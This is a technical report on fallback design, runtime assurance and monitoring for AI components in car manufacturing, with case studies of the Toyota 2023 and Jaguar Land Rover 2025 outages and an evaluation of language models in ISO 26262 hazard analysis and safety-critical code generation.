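| Manual work | People can do the essential part in time | Trained staff, forms and an offline contact list | A shift, or longer with relief staff |
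| Controlled stop | Nothing else is safe or available | A stopping sequence and room for unfinished work | Indefinitely, at a growing cost |

A second model can keep the line at full speed, but an identical copy contains the same mistakes, so one fault can disable both the main system and its backup. This is called a common-cause failure. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in engineering and operations, reports that experience with digital controls in nuclear plants points to software faults in identical copies as the main concern of this kind. The established defence is to build the backup differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or sensors reduces shared failures in systems with learned components.

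An engineering office that uses a language model through a cloud service could pay for a second model as a backup. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services, so two models in the same data centre may fail together. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classifies 156 serious incidents, recommends intelligent failover, an automatic switch to a working copy. This helps when a server breaks, but not when both copies have the same faulty configuration.

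The office could also keep an open model on its own computers. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 user-reported failures of such models and traced the main reliability problems to configuration and deployment rather than flaws in the models. A standby model that nobody has started for six months may therefore not start when the office needs it.

Rules are cruder than a model but easier to check. For software that orders parts, Dai and colleagues suggest classic stock-control rules as a fallback. One such rule might be to order enough brake hoses to bring the stock up to 600 whenever it falls below 200. At the weld station, a rule could flag every curve with a marked drop in resistance, but many of those welds are sound, so inspectors would have more work.

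The last approved result can serve as a fallback for a shift rota or a robot path, but not for a weld, because each weld is new. The copy has to be in place before the outage. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes how the company sends login credentials to its servers in advance. The credentials stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the system that distributes them fails. A van depot could likewise download the next day's assignments every evening.

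Manual work can usually handle only a small part of the normal volume. If a system processes 3,000 parts orders an hour and a clerk needs two minutes for each, ten clerks can handle 300 an hour, or 10%. The plant therefore has to decide beforehand which orders come first. If the clerks cannot keep up with even the essential orders, the plant needs a controlled stop. In a paint shop, stopping safely may require emptying the oven first.

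A plant does not have to try these options in order. After an unsafe output, for example, it should skip every copy of the model that produced it.

### Detecting a missing service

A heartbeat is a short signal that a service sends at regular intervals. If the weld service sends one every second, the line controller might declare the service missing after three seconds without a signal. But the heartbeat can continue after the model freezes, because a separate part of the program often sends it. The controller can test more of the system if, once a minute, it submits a stored weld curve with a known answer.

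A deadline catches a service that is running but too slow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Resiliency in Distributed Systems* suggests basing it on the 99.9th percentile of response times, the time within which 999 out of 1,000 answers arrive. One answer in 1,000 will then miss the deadline even when nothing is wrong, or 1,500 false timeouts in a shift of 1.5 million welds. The line has about a minute for each decision, so the engineers can set a longer deadline. A robot that needs its path correction within milliseconds can't wait, so it should continue on its programmed path if that path is safe.

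Brooker (2022) points out in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that retrying a failed request helps with a brief network fault but can make an overload worse. If every weld station retries three times, an overloaded server receives up to four times as many requests. A circuit breaker prevents this by blocking calls after repeated failures. It might block them for 30 seconds after five failures in a row, then let one test request through and restore the connection if an answer arrives. While calls are blocked, each station uses its fallback. A single breaker for the whole plant would be a mistake if the fault affected only one line, because it would also cut off stations that were still getting answers.

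### Detecting an unsafe output

A range check rejects values that cannot be right, such as a path correction of 40 mm where the gap is never wider than 5 mm, but it misses plausible errors, such as a correction of 2 mm that should have been 1 mm. Range checks also apply to groups of results. Each car at Neckarsulm has about 5,000 welds, so a model that normally flags one weld in 1,000 should produce about ten flags over two cars. If flags occur independently, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000, so a plant that sees none should suspect that the model is passing everything.

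An independent monitor with its own sensor can find errors within the plausible range, but it needs a rule for when it disagrees with the system, since the monitor may be wrong. At the weld station, the safer rule is to hold the body until someone has tested the joint.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a learned component report "unknown" or a degraded status when an input is missing or its uncertainty is too high. The system that receives this status can then start its fallback instead of acting on a guess.

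When the plant detects a fault in a model, it also has to find out how many earlier outputs were wrong. If it tests the weld model with known curves once an hour and the model fails, every car since the last test it passed is suspect. At one car every 96 seconds, that is up to 38 cars, or about six if the plant tests every ten minutes. The plant needs a record of which model version judged each weld, and enough space to hold the suspect cars.

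### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets an unverified AI system control a machine while a simpler, verified system stands ready to override it. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components:

- a high-performance controller, which may be a learned model and comes with no guarantee of safety
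- a safe controller, which is simple and handles dangerous situations
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in control

The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a learned controller drives a transport robot through a plant at 2 metres per second. The safe controller can only brake, slowing the robot by 1 metre per second every second. Braking takes 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres, and a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act adds 0.4 metres. The monitor must switch by the time an obstacle is 2.4 metres away. On an oily floor that halves the braking force, the distance is 4.4 metres.

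If engineers always assume an oily floor, the monitor will interrupt the learned controller far more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots with a system that works out the safe region for the current conditions and can choose among several safe controllers. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. The researchers also warn that safety filters, a related method that corrects commands instead of switching controllers, can cause chattering, or rapid changes back and forth.

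Runtime assurance is appealing because nobody has to prove the AI correct. Zheng and colleagues report that formal verification has severe scaling problems with large models, and they favour concentrating proofs on parts whose correctness engineers can specify. The guarantee from runtime assurance still depends on the monitor's sensors. If the monitor and the learned controller share a camera that misses a pallet, neither will brake.

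The Simplex design is harder to apply where no physical boundary exists. Engineers can measure a robot's distance from a wall, but not how close a hazard analysis is to being wrong. *GURU* extends the design to AI agents by placing a rules engine between them and a verified solver. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a similar gate in front of changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems. The gate strictly enforces its approval procedure, but it recognises mistaken changes only with some probability. An engineering office should expect the same limitation in any automatic check on the meaning of a drafted requirement.

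### Signal, trigger, action

A system can also lose authority in steps, rather than switching directly from full trust to the fallback. Dai and colleagues propose a loop in which each warning signal has a trigger, a prepared action and a person responsible for escalation. The signals include the remaining distance to a safety limit, how often an action hits a limit, signs of an unstable queue, and the rate of near misses. When a signal crosses a hard threshold, the system narrows the range of actions it may take. If the breaches persist, it reverts to a conservative policy. If a high-risk state continues, a person must authorise an action before the system commits to it.

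An invented example is a sealing robot that may correct its path by up to 2 mm:

| Signal | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections that reach the 2 mm limit | Three cars out of 20 | Reduce the limit to 1 mm |
| Corrections that reach the 1 mm limit | Three of the next 20 cars | Return to the programmed path without AI |
| Gaps in the sealant | Gaps continue on the programmed path | A quality engineer must approve the release of each body |

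The threshold has to balance missed problems, false alarms, delay and human reviewers' workload. Suppose 1% of cars reach the 2 mm limit by chance when the robot is working normally. If one such car triggered the action, 18% of groups of 20 cars would set off a false alarm, or almost three groups in a shift of 300 cars. If it took three cars, about one group in 1,000 would. But if a real fault makes 30% of cars reach the limit, the third such car arrives after ten cars on average, or 16 minutes, compared with about five minutes for the first. That delay is probably acceptable for cosmetic sealant, but if a gap could let exhaust gas into the cabin, the plant should accept the false alarms.

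Dai and colleagues also want a record of the state, trigger, action and reason at every step. Their framework is conceptual, so it offers a structure for such rules but no measurements showing which thresholds work.

### A person or an automatic fallback as the last resort

The loop ends with a person, which suits decisions that can wait. People disagree more about whether a person should also be the last resort when time is short.

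Tan (2026) argues in *Defining AI-Native Systems* for a verified fallback that does not use AI. Tan's main evidence comes from automated driving, where handing control back to a driver at short notice proved so awkward that it became more practical to aim for vehicles that handle their own fallback. People pay less attention as automation improves, then have to take over at the most difficult moment. Tan applies this lesson to computer systems, where a verified fallback means that the whole system's worst case is no worse than the fallback's.

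That guarantee holds only if the switch takes a limited time, is reversible, and does not corrupt data that both versions use. At the weld station, a crashing model might leave a half-written "pass" in a car's record. If the verified backup reads that entry as a finished result, it will release an untested weld. The switch therefore has to cancel unfinished results before the backup starts.

The case for a human fallback is that people can notice what the designers left out. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe humans as ultimately responsible for functional safety, and recommend limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment without a human in the loop. They expect operators to contribute context and to keep their skills by taking part. But they caution that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they accept conventional automation as a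 fallback. These two points bring their position closer to Tan's.

Tan's argument is stronger when time is short and engineers can define a safe response in advance. In the earlier staffing example, 6% of requests waited more than a minute even with four inspectors on duty, so a person could not be the only protection for a weld decision due within a minute. Automatically diverting the body to a side bay takes seconds and needs no judgement. An inspector can then decide what to do with it.

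The argument is weaker when the right response depends on facts that nobody foresaw. A verified program is only as good as its specification, and Tan's driving analogy does not show that a specification can be written for every task. If a decision is needed within seconds but no response is reliably safe, neither option is adequate, and the plant should redesign the process to allow more time.

### What a fallback adds to availability

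Suppose a weld service is available 99.9% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the service is down for 8.76 hours. If a fallback works 95% of the time and its failures are independent of the service's, the uncovered time is

8.76 × 0.05 = 0.44 hours.

Now suppose that one cause disables both systems in a tenth of the outages, measured by duration. Those outages leave 0.876 hours uncovered. In the rest, the fallback still fails 5% of the time, which adds 0.394 hours:

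8.76 × 0.1 + 8.76 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 1.27 hours.

The uncovered time has almost tripled. Even a fallback that never failed on its own would leave 0.88 hours uncovered. Halving the share of common-cause outages to 5% would help slightly more, reducing the total to 0.85 hours with the existing fallback. Engineers should therefore look for shared power supplies, networks, login servers and disks before they spend money on a better backup.

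The calculation assumes an instant switch. If the 8.76 hours consist of 12 outages and each switch takes five minutes, the delays add about 50 minutes, for a total of roughly 2.1 hours. The figure also leaves out unsafe outputs, because a service that gives wrong answers on time still counts as available.

The 95% is hard to establish for a fallback that the plant rarely uses. If the fallback worked in 19 of 20 drills, its true success rate could still be as low as 75%. AWS's engineers almost never use fallbacks in their own software, partly because they find fallbacks hard to test and hidden faults may appear only years later.

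AWS gives an example from around 2001, when Amazon's shopping site showed delivery times from a cache on each web server. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database directly. This worked for months, until the caches all failed at about the same time and the queries overwhelmed the database. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped worldwide because they relied on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the delivery times.

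AWS prefers to make the main system more reliable, or to run the alternative all the time so that faults show up early. A weld station could follow this advice by applying its simple rule to every weld alongside the model. The advice is less useful for physical work, and AWS accepts in the same article that an airport needs whiteboards in case its displays fail. A car plant can't inspect every joint by ultrasound alongside the model, but it can have inspectors use ultrasound every week.

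### Toyota's ordering system, August 2023

Toyota lost its parts-ordering system and the backup to the same cause. It did routine maintenance on the system's servers on 27 August 2023. Toyota said staff were deleting and organising data in the database when the disk ran out of space and the system stopped. The backup ran on the same system, so it failed in a similar way and Toyota could not switch over. This was not an AI failure, and Toyota ruled out a cyberattack.

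Toyota's ordering system malfunctioned on 28 August. Some plants stopped with the first shift the next day, and by the evening shift Toyota had suspended 28 lines in all 14 of its domestic plants. Those plants make about a third of Toyota's cars worldwide, according to a Reuters estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Toyota Shut Down 14 Factories Due to 'Insufficient Disk Space'*. Staff restored the system on 29 August by moving the data to a server with more capacity, and the plants restarted the following day.

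Toyota did not say what the failure cost or describe a manual way of ordering parts. Clerks probably could not have kept the lines running by hand, because a plant that holds few parts in stock needs to order constantly. More disk space would have prevented this failure, but storing the backup separately would also have protected against other faults in the shared system.

### Jaguar Land Rover's cyberattack, September 2025

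Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped for much longer. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2 September 2025), JLR announced that it had shut down its own systems to limit the effects of a cyberattack. This wasn't an AI failure either. The shutdown covered all of JLR's global systems, so a backup on the company network would have been useless while it lasted.

JLR's British factories stopped production for five weeks from 1 September, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The company began a phased restart on 8 October and says production returned to normal levels in mid-November. It then needed more time to distribute cars around the world.

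JLR reported attack-related costs of £196 million for the quarter to September and £64 million for the next quarter. This £260 million total does not include all the lost sales. JLR's full-year profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, which it blames on the attack, American tariffs, competition in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the country at about £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. The centre expected JLR to bear over half of that cost.

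Manual work kept some office functions going. JLR set up a help desk for suppliers and a manual system for paying their outstanding invoices. Dealers registered new cars by telephoning the licensing authority about each one, according to Autocar's *Police and cyber experts brought in as JLR remains crippled by hack*. But dealers could not order parts or code the parts they had to customers' cars. While JLR could not build cars, it used the time for development and testing work on its electric models.

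A person can complete a payment or registration with a form or a telephone because each one is a separate transaction. Assembling a car is much harder to coordinate by hand because it depends on thousands of parts arriving in order. A company can use this distinction to plan its manual work before an outage.

### Returning to normal

JLR restarted in stages. By 25 September, it had increased its computing capacity for invoices, restored the financial system for selling cars to dealers, and begun returning its parts centre to full operation. Those steps brought in cash and kept customers' cars on the road while the factories were still closed. The factories restarted from 8 October, beginning with engines, batteries, stamped panels and the body and paint shops. The assembly lines restarted slightly later because they need the output of those operations.

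A plant also has to clear its backlog after an outage. If an ordering system is down for 24 hours and can then process orders 25% faster than new ones arrive, it will need 24 / 0.25 = 96 hours, or four days, to catch up. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends queuing requests while the main system is down, but some will be out of date by the time the system returns. For example, a queued request to book a van for repair is unnecessary if the depot has already arranged it by telephone. Each request therefore needs an expiry time, and staff should process urgent requests first rather than in order of arrival.

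Somebody then has to enter the handwritten records into the database. Each entry should show the vehicle, the time, the decision and who made it, and be marked as manual. If 1% of 400 handwritten weld results are mistyped, four cars have a wrong record, and one of those may show an untested joint as tested. A second person should check every record for a safety-critical joint and a sample of the rest. Staff should also compare the records with the physical stock, because a paper note can go missing without leaving a gap in the database. Until these checks are complete, engineers should not let any model learn from the data.

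Switching back to the AI should be harder to trigger than switching to the fallback. If both switches use the same threshold, a system close to the limit can alternate between the AI and the fallback every few minutes. A plant might switch to the fallback after three failed checks but require an hour of successful checks before switching back.

Recovery from a brief network fault can be automatic. After an unsafe output, a cyberattack or an unexplained stop, a named person should authorise the restart, because a system that is responding again may still contain the original fault. Toyota's plants resumed with a temporary measure for the first shift, and the company later verified its countermeasures by reproducing the failure. JLR planned its restart with cybersecurity specialists, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the police.

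At a weld station, the quality manager could have the authority to approve the restart, with a deputy on every shift. An engineer would first confirm the cause and the repair, and the inspectors would account for every suspect car. The production manager can advise on timing but should not be able to approve the restart alone, because they are under the most pressure to get the line moving.

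## Vehicle engineering: AI in hazard analysis and software development

In vehicle engineering, an unsafe AI output usually does more harm than an outage. A draft hazard analysis can look complete but omit a hazard or rate it too low, and the engineers who work from it have little reason to check it again.

### How a hazard gets its ASIL

In a HARA, engineers combine each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could hurt someone. They then rate every combination in three ways.

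| Rating | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival, or death |
| Exposure | E0: the situation is too unlikely to consider | E4: the situation is common |
| Controllability | C0: people can generally avoid the harm | C3: people can hardly avoid the harm, or not at all |

ISO 26262 uses a lookup table to convert the three classes into an ASIL. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, reproduces the table in its analysis of automated lane centring. If no class is zero, engineers can get the same result by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

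One of NHTSA's examples is a car that steers too little to stay in its lane at over 100 km/h. The crash could kill someone (S3), cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this situation (E4), and a distracted driver could hardly prevent the crash (C3), so the hazard is rated ASIL D. If the system keeps the driver attentive, the rating drops to ASIL B. NHTSA rated five hazards in 48 driving scenarios, for six combinations of automation level and driver attention. That makes up to 1,440 ratings, so engineers would understandably like help.

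*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies the same method to fleet operations, in this case driverless vehicles in a depot. For each function, the researchers considered what would happen if it was lost, did too much, did too little or worked intermittently, and identified eight hazards. They assessed the risk at two speed ranges, below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, and with pedestrians either kept out of the area or free to walk through it. A fence can therefore change a risk rating, but an AI tool can't account for the fence unless someone includes it in the input.

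### SAFARI: nine models and 3,000 real cases

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard cases from industrial projects and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. Certified safety engineers had originally analysed the cases in workshops. Each prompt included three similar past cases. The models had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate severity, exposure and controllability, which determine the ASIL.

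The researchers scored the ratings by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each ASIL so that a rare rating counts as much as a common one. Each F1 score combines how many of the cases given that rating were rated correctly with how many of the cases that should have received it did. A perfect score is 1. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 and got 41.5% of the ASILs right.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first generally made the ratings worse. Among cases that experts had rated ASIL A, B or C, the share that the models wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest rating in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Events rated QM don't get a safety goal, so in a project with 200 hazardous events that deserve an ASIL, these averages would leave about 30 without a safety goal when the models don't write out their reasoning and 82 when they do.

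Overall accuracy can hide this problem. With written reasoning, one Qwen model raised its accuracy from 23.7% to 53.3%, the best in the test. QM is a very common rating in the data, so a model can probably gain accuracy by assigning it more often, even though it misses more real hazards. An engineering office that tests its own tool should therefore count wrong QM ratings separately.

A few simple rules did surprisingly well compared with the models. For controllability, Wu and colleagues assigned C2 if the car had no driver or the other road user was within the safe distance, and C0 otherwise. This rule beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, although it scored only 0.145. For the ASIL, the rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations.

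Disagreement between experts probably explains only a small part of the low scores. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries. But they were checking existing ratings, and two teams that started from scratch might agree less often.

*SAFARI* covers only one type of malfunction, unrequested drive force, and results could differ for brakes or steering. The test also predates the newest models, which may do better. A company should repeat the test on its own unpublished past analyses before it gives a newer model more authority.

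### Which steps need an expert

Controllability was the hardest rating to predict, with a best macro-F1 of 0.216. In one case, unwanted drive force occurs as a car slows from 40 km/h at a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated controllability C1, which gives ASIL B. The model matched their severity and exposure ratings but chose C3, which gives ASIL D. The experts' rating is plausible because, without the unwanted force, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes firmly would stop in about 20 metres. The model's error would make development needlessly expensive, while too low an ASIL would remove protection.

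Wu and colleagues describe the models as good at writing plausible hazards, and the models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. But no model scored above 0.20 out of 1 on the causal chain that leads to the hazardous event. The models often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or the distance to the next car. In one example, the model left out a downhill road that the experts' description mentions. The scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention the slope either, so the input may partly explain the omission.

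The results suggest the following division of work.

| HARA step | Result in *SAFARI* | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| List the people at risk | 0.93 or higher in 16 of 18 tests | AI drafts, an engineer checks |
| Describe the hazardous event | Causal chain: 0.20 at best | An engineer describes the situation, AI suggests additions |
| Rate severity | 0.514 at best | AI proposes, an engineer decides |
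| Rate exposure | 0.318 at best | An engineer decides, with data on how people use the car |
| Rate controllability | 0.216 at best | An expert decides without seeing the AI's rating |
| Derive the ASIL | The three ratings determine it | Ordinary software looks it up |

A fixed rule should also send every AI-proposed QM rating to an expert, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A QM rating ends the safety work on a hazard, so later steps are unlikely to expose an incorrect one.

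### Four ways to combine an engineer and an AI

The order of the steps matters, as well as who does each one. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an AI draft narrows the range of hazards its reviewer considers. The "shadow" is the set of hazards the reviewer would have found alone but doesn't look for after reading the draft.

Siddique uses a mathematical model to compare four ways of working. Siddique assumes that an engineer alone finds 85% of all hazards (H) and that the AI finds 65% (A).

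| Way of working | Share of hazards found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, an engineer reviews | A + (1 − A) × r × H | 68% |
| Engineers and AI work separately, then merge their lists | 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ)(1 − H)ᵏ(1 − A) | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis, AI does the formatting and cross-references | H × (1 − εδ) | 84% |
| An engineer works first, then AI looks for gaps | H + (1 − H) × a × (1 − v) × A | 90% |

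In the first formula, r is the share of the reviewer's independent ability that survives. Siddique multiplies four factors to get it. The draft's way of dividing up the problem leaves 80% of the possible hazards within view. The reviewer spends only 30% of the effort looking for new hazards and the rest checking the draft. The reviewer keeps 70% of the findings that the AI did not make, and discards the others out of self-doubt. Finally, managers see how fast the AI is and cut the time for the analysis to 60%. The product is

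r = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10,

so the pair finds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the hazards. That is 17 percentage points fewer than the engineer would find without the AI.

For separate work, k is the number of engineers (three), ρ is the correlation between the analyses (0.3), and s is the chance of a shared blind spot (0.4). For formatting, ε is the chance that the AI's work spills over into the core analysis (3%), and δ is the share of hazards this affects (50%). Raising ε to 15% lowers the result from 84% to 79%. In the last formula, a is the share of the AI's suggestions that the engineer accepts (70%), and v measures how far the engineer's list restricts the AI's search (30%).

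### What the percentages depend on

Siddique assumed all these values, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so the precise results, such as 68% and 90%, are only illustrative. The values are consistent with research on automation bias, and Siddique also cites a field experiment in which AI help lowered consultants' performance by 19 points on a task beyond the AI's abilities.

One printed figure is also wrong. Siddique derives the minimum A at which an AI draft with one reviewer is at least as good as the engineer alone:

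A ≥ H(1 − r) / (1 − rH).

The paper gives this threshold as 0.74, but the formula with the paper's own values gives 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914, or about 0.84. At 0.74, the pair would find only 76% of the hazards. The correction strengthens Siddique's case, because an AI would have to be almost as good as the engineer before its draft could safely come first.

The conclusion depends mostly on r, the share of independent ability that reviewers keep. Siddique assumes 10%, but with the same H and A, the AI-first method would match the engineer alone if r were about 67%. A company could estimate r by giving half its engineers an AI draft and the other half a blank page, then comparing both groups' lists with the known hazards of an older system.

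The comparison is also biased towards separate work, because it uses three engineers for that method and one for the AI-first method. With three reviewers, the AI-first method would find 73%. Three engineers working separately would find 87.8% without the AI and 87.9% with it, so almost all the benefit comes from the extra people. With one engineer, the formula gives 84%, less than the engineer's own 85%, which is impossible because merging a second list can't remove hazards from the first. The formula deducts 12 points for shared blind spots, but the 85% baseline doesn't include that deduction.

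Time pressure matters even more. Siddique's description of the engineer-first method includes it, but the formula leaves it out. If managers cut the engineer's time to 60% here as well, the result drops from 90% to 67%, slightly below the AI-first method. An office that adopts the engineer-first method may therefore gain nothing unless it protects the hours for the first analysis.

Even with these problems, a sensible default for hazard analysis is for the engineer to work first and consult the AI afterwards. This keeps an AI draft from anchoring the engineer's initial analysis, and the AI can still add hazards. But the model counts only hazards found and ignores wrong ratings, so an expert still has to decide on controllability.

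### Tool confidence levels

An AI assistant's tool confidence level (TCL) under ISO 26262 depends on two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a tool error could not affect the product's safety, either by entering the product or by letting someone else's error through, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or detect a tool error, TD2 if medium, and TD3 in all other cases.

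According to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, TI1 always leads to TCL1. With TI2, detection ratings TD1, TD2 and TD3 lead to TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively. TCL1 tools need no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 tools require evidence that they are fit for their purpose.

These ratings apply to a particular use of a tool, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out. Suppose a code assistant drafts a function that limits a motor's torque. The same assistant could plausibly get all three levels:

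| Use and later checks | Impact | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats the minutes of a design meeting | TI1 | Makes no difference | TCL1 |
| Drafts the function; a colleague reads and approves it | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Drafts the function; static analysis and another engineer's tests cover the main cases | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Drafts the function; static analysis and another engineer's tests cover every requirement and limit value, and have caught planted errors | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |

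Validas, which sells tool qualification, explains that tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) means the team should not trust the tool and has to check everything it produces, though the rating is easy to misread as a mark of quality. If those checks are slow, qualifying the tool can be cheaper.

If an AI reviewer approves faulty code, the error can go unnoticed. For this reason, Validas expects verification tools to be TCL3, the strictest tool confidence level, in most cases. An office that adds an AI reviewer to reduce human checks may therefore have to qualify the reviewer.

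ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool: evidence from past use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool itself, and development to a safety standard. The weight given to each method depends on the ASIL of the function, according to itemis' *Tool Qualification*. Past use is weak evidence for a cloud-based language model, because the provider may replace the version that was used.

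The 2018 edition of these rules is still current. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the next edition, which also covers confidence in software tools.

### Why a signature is not a check

In the worked example, the colleague's approval did not improve the detection rating. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools*, the rating depends on the team's confidence that it will catch an error, and TD3 applies whenever the team can't justify a better rating. Listing a "human review" in a process document doesn't justify one by itself, because it shows that someone will look at the code but not that they will find the mistake.

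Automation bias is one reason reviewers miss mistakes in AI-generated code. They may also never have seen the requirement, in which case they cannot tell a wrong limit value from the right one.

A review can earn credit if the team specifies what the reviewer checks and measures how often the review catches errors, for example by planting known ones. If reviewers find all of 30 planted errors, the team can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of errors of that kind. That may support a medium rating, but a high rating would probably also require automatic tests.

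*Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that tests AI-generated code in a driving simulator and sends only the best versions to an engineer. It proposes using the failed versions as a convenient supply of planted errors. The team can occasionally send one to the engineer to see whether they reject it.

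### Code for four driving functions

Nouri and colleagues, who work at Volvo Cars and universities in Gothenburg, used this process to compare six models. Each model wrote code for four driving functions, 20 times per function. GPT-4 did best on every function. Its code passed all tests in all 20 attempts at a simple braking function, 18 at a lane change, six at keeping a safe distance from the car in front, and one at swerving to avoid a collision. No other model produced a working version of the swerving function.

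These success rates are out of date because the newest GPT-4 version in the test dates from April 2024. The models also wrote Python rather than the C or C++ that control units usually run. Reviewers can still use the kinds of mistakes the models made as a checklist.

Some mistakes stop the program. To calculate the time to a collision, the code divides the gap between two cars by the speed at which it is closing. A 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second leaves four seconds. If both cars travel at the same speed, the code divides by zero and the program stops. The code from most of the models did not handle this case. A simulator test that includes it will reveal the error at once.

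Other mistakes produce code that runs but is unsafe. Some versions of the code GPT-4 wrote changed lanes too late because the model had chosen a poor safety distance. The researchers had deliberately left the distance unspecified, since the right value comes from regulations, standards or a company's own experience. Code with a wrong value looks normal, so an engineer should provide such values in the requirement or approve each one separately.

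### A checking tool that developers run themselves

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a more recent trial, in a working development team, of a coding assistant that Amazon Web Services built with the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. The assistant has separate tools for generating code, editing it, and checking it against rules that AUMOVIO's engineers consider important. Most coding agents decide when to check their work, but here developers can also run the checking tool directly on any code, including code that people wrote.

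Nine developers used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. In a survey afterwards, the checking tool received four of the ten votes for most-used tool and the other two tools received three each, a difference too small to mean much. More interestingly, developers ran the checks on existing human-written code, which shows that the tool has a use that does not depend on AI-generated code.

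The survey also shows limited trust. Only one of the nine developers reported that the generated code always followed the rules, while five said it did most of the time. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely. The researchers did not record how often anyone used each tool, or whether any generated code ended up in a product.

Zinovyeva and colleagues also counted rule violations in 822 functions and compared the generated versions with AUMOVIO's production code.

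| Average violations per function | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model result | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Worst model result | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| Human production code | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, even the worst model result scores better than the engineers' code. Zinovyeva and colleagues explain that this does not show better quality, because the checker searches only one function at a time for certain patterns, such as a test that a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) is valid. An engineer may leave out that test because another part of the program has already done it. The checker doesn't examine that other part, so it counts a violation. The models score well because they tend to add the test everywhere, but the extra tests use memory and make the program's timing harder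 to analyse.

The models also had an advantage, because their prompts contained the rules the checker used for scoring. The researchers did not test whether the generated code compiled, ran or met its requirements, so a function could have no violations and still calculate the wrong torque.

The checker catches common slips quickly, but the researchers state that production work also needs established analysis tools. They also recommend keeping the checker independent of the generator. The two should also run on separate infrastructure, because the assistant's requests go through one cloud gateway and an outage could disable both generation and checking. A conventional analyser on the developers' own computers would let them keep checking code they write by hand.

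### Few human interventions or a qualified workflow

A company might need very few people in software development if automatic checks can catch most errors. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes that AI tools design the software architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. The company would classify every AI tool under ISO 26262 and check the tools' output with conventional methods, such as static analysis and code coverage. Slotosch concludes that only a minimal number of human interventions would remain, but acknowledges that the concept is mostly theoretical and lacks practical experience. Slotosch co-founded Validas, which would benefit from more tool classification.

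Siddique objects to the focus on tools because tool qualification deals with outputs that are right or wrong. If an AI drafts a list of 40 real hazards and omits a 41st, every entry is correct and the tool has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, but the list may stop the reviewer from looking further. Siddique therefore wants companies to qualify the whole workflow, including who works first, what each person sees and how much time they have. The draft of TS 22440 has an annex on AI-based tools, but Siddique finds that it does not cover these different ways of working.

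Slotosch and Siddique are partly discussing different tasks. Slotosch's case is strongest for code, where a compiler, an analyser and a test can each reject a bad result regardless of who wrote it. Hazard analysis has no comparable test, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check it against. Siddique's case is stronger there, although the size of the effect is unknown.

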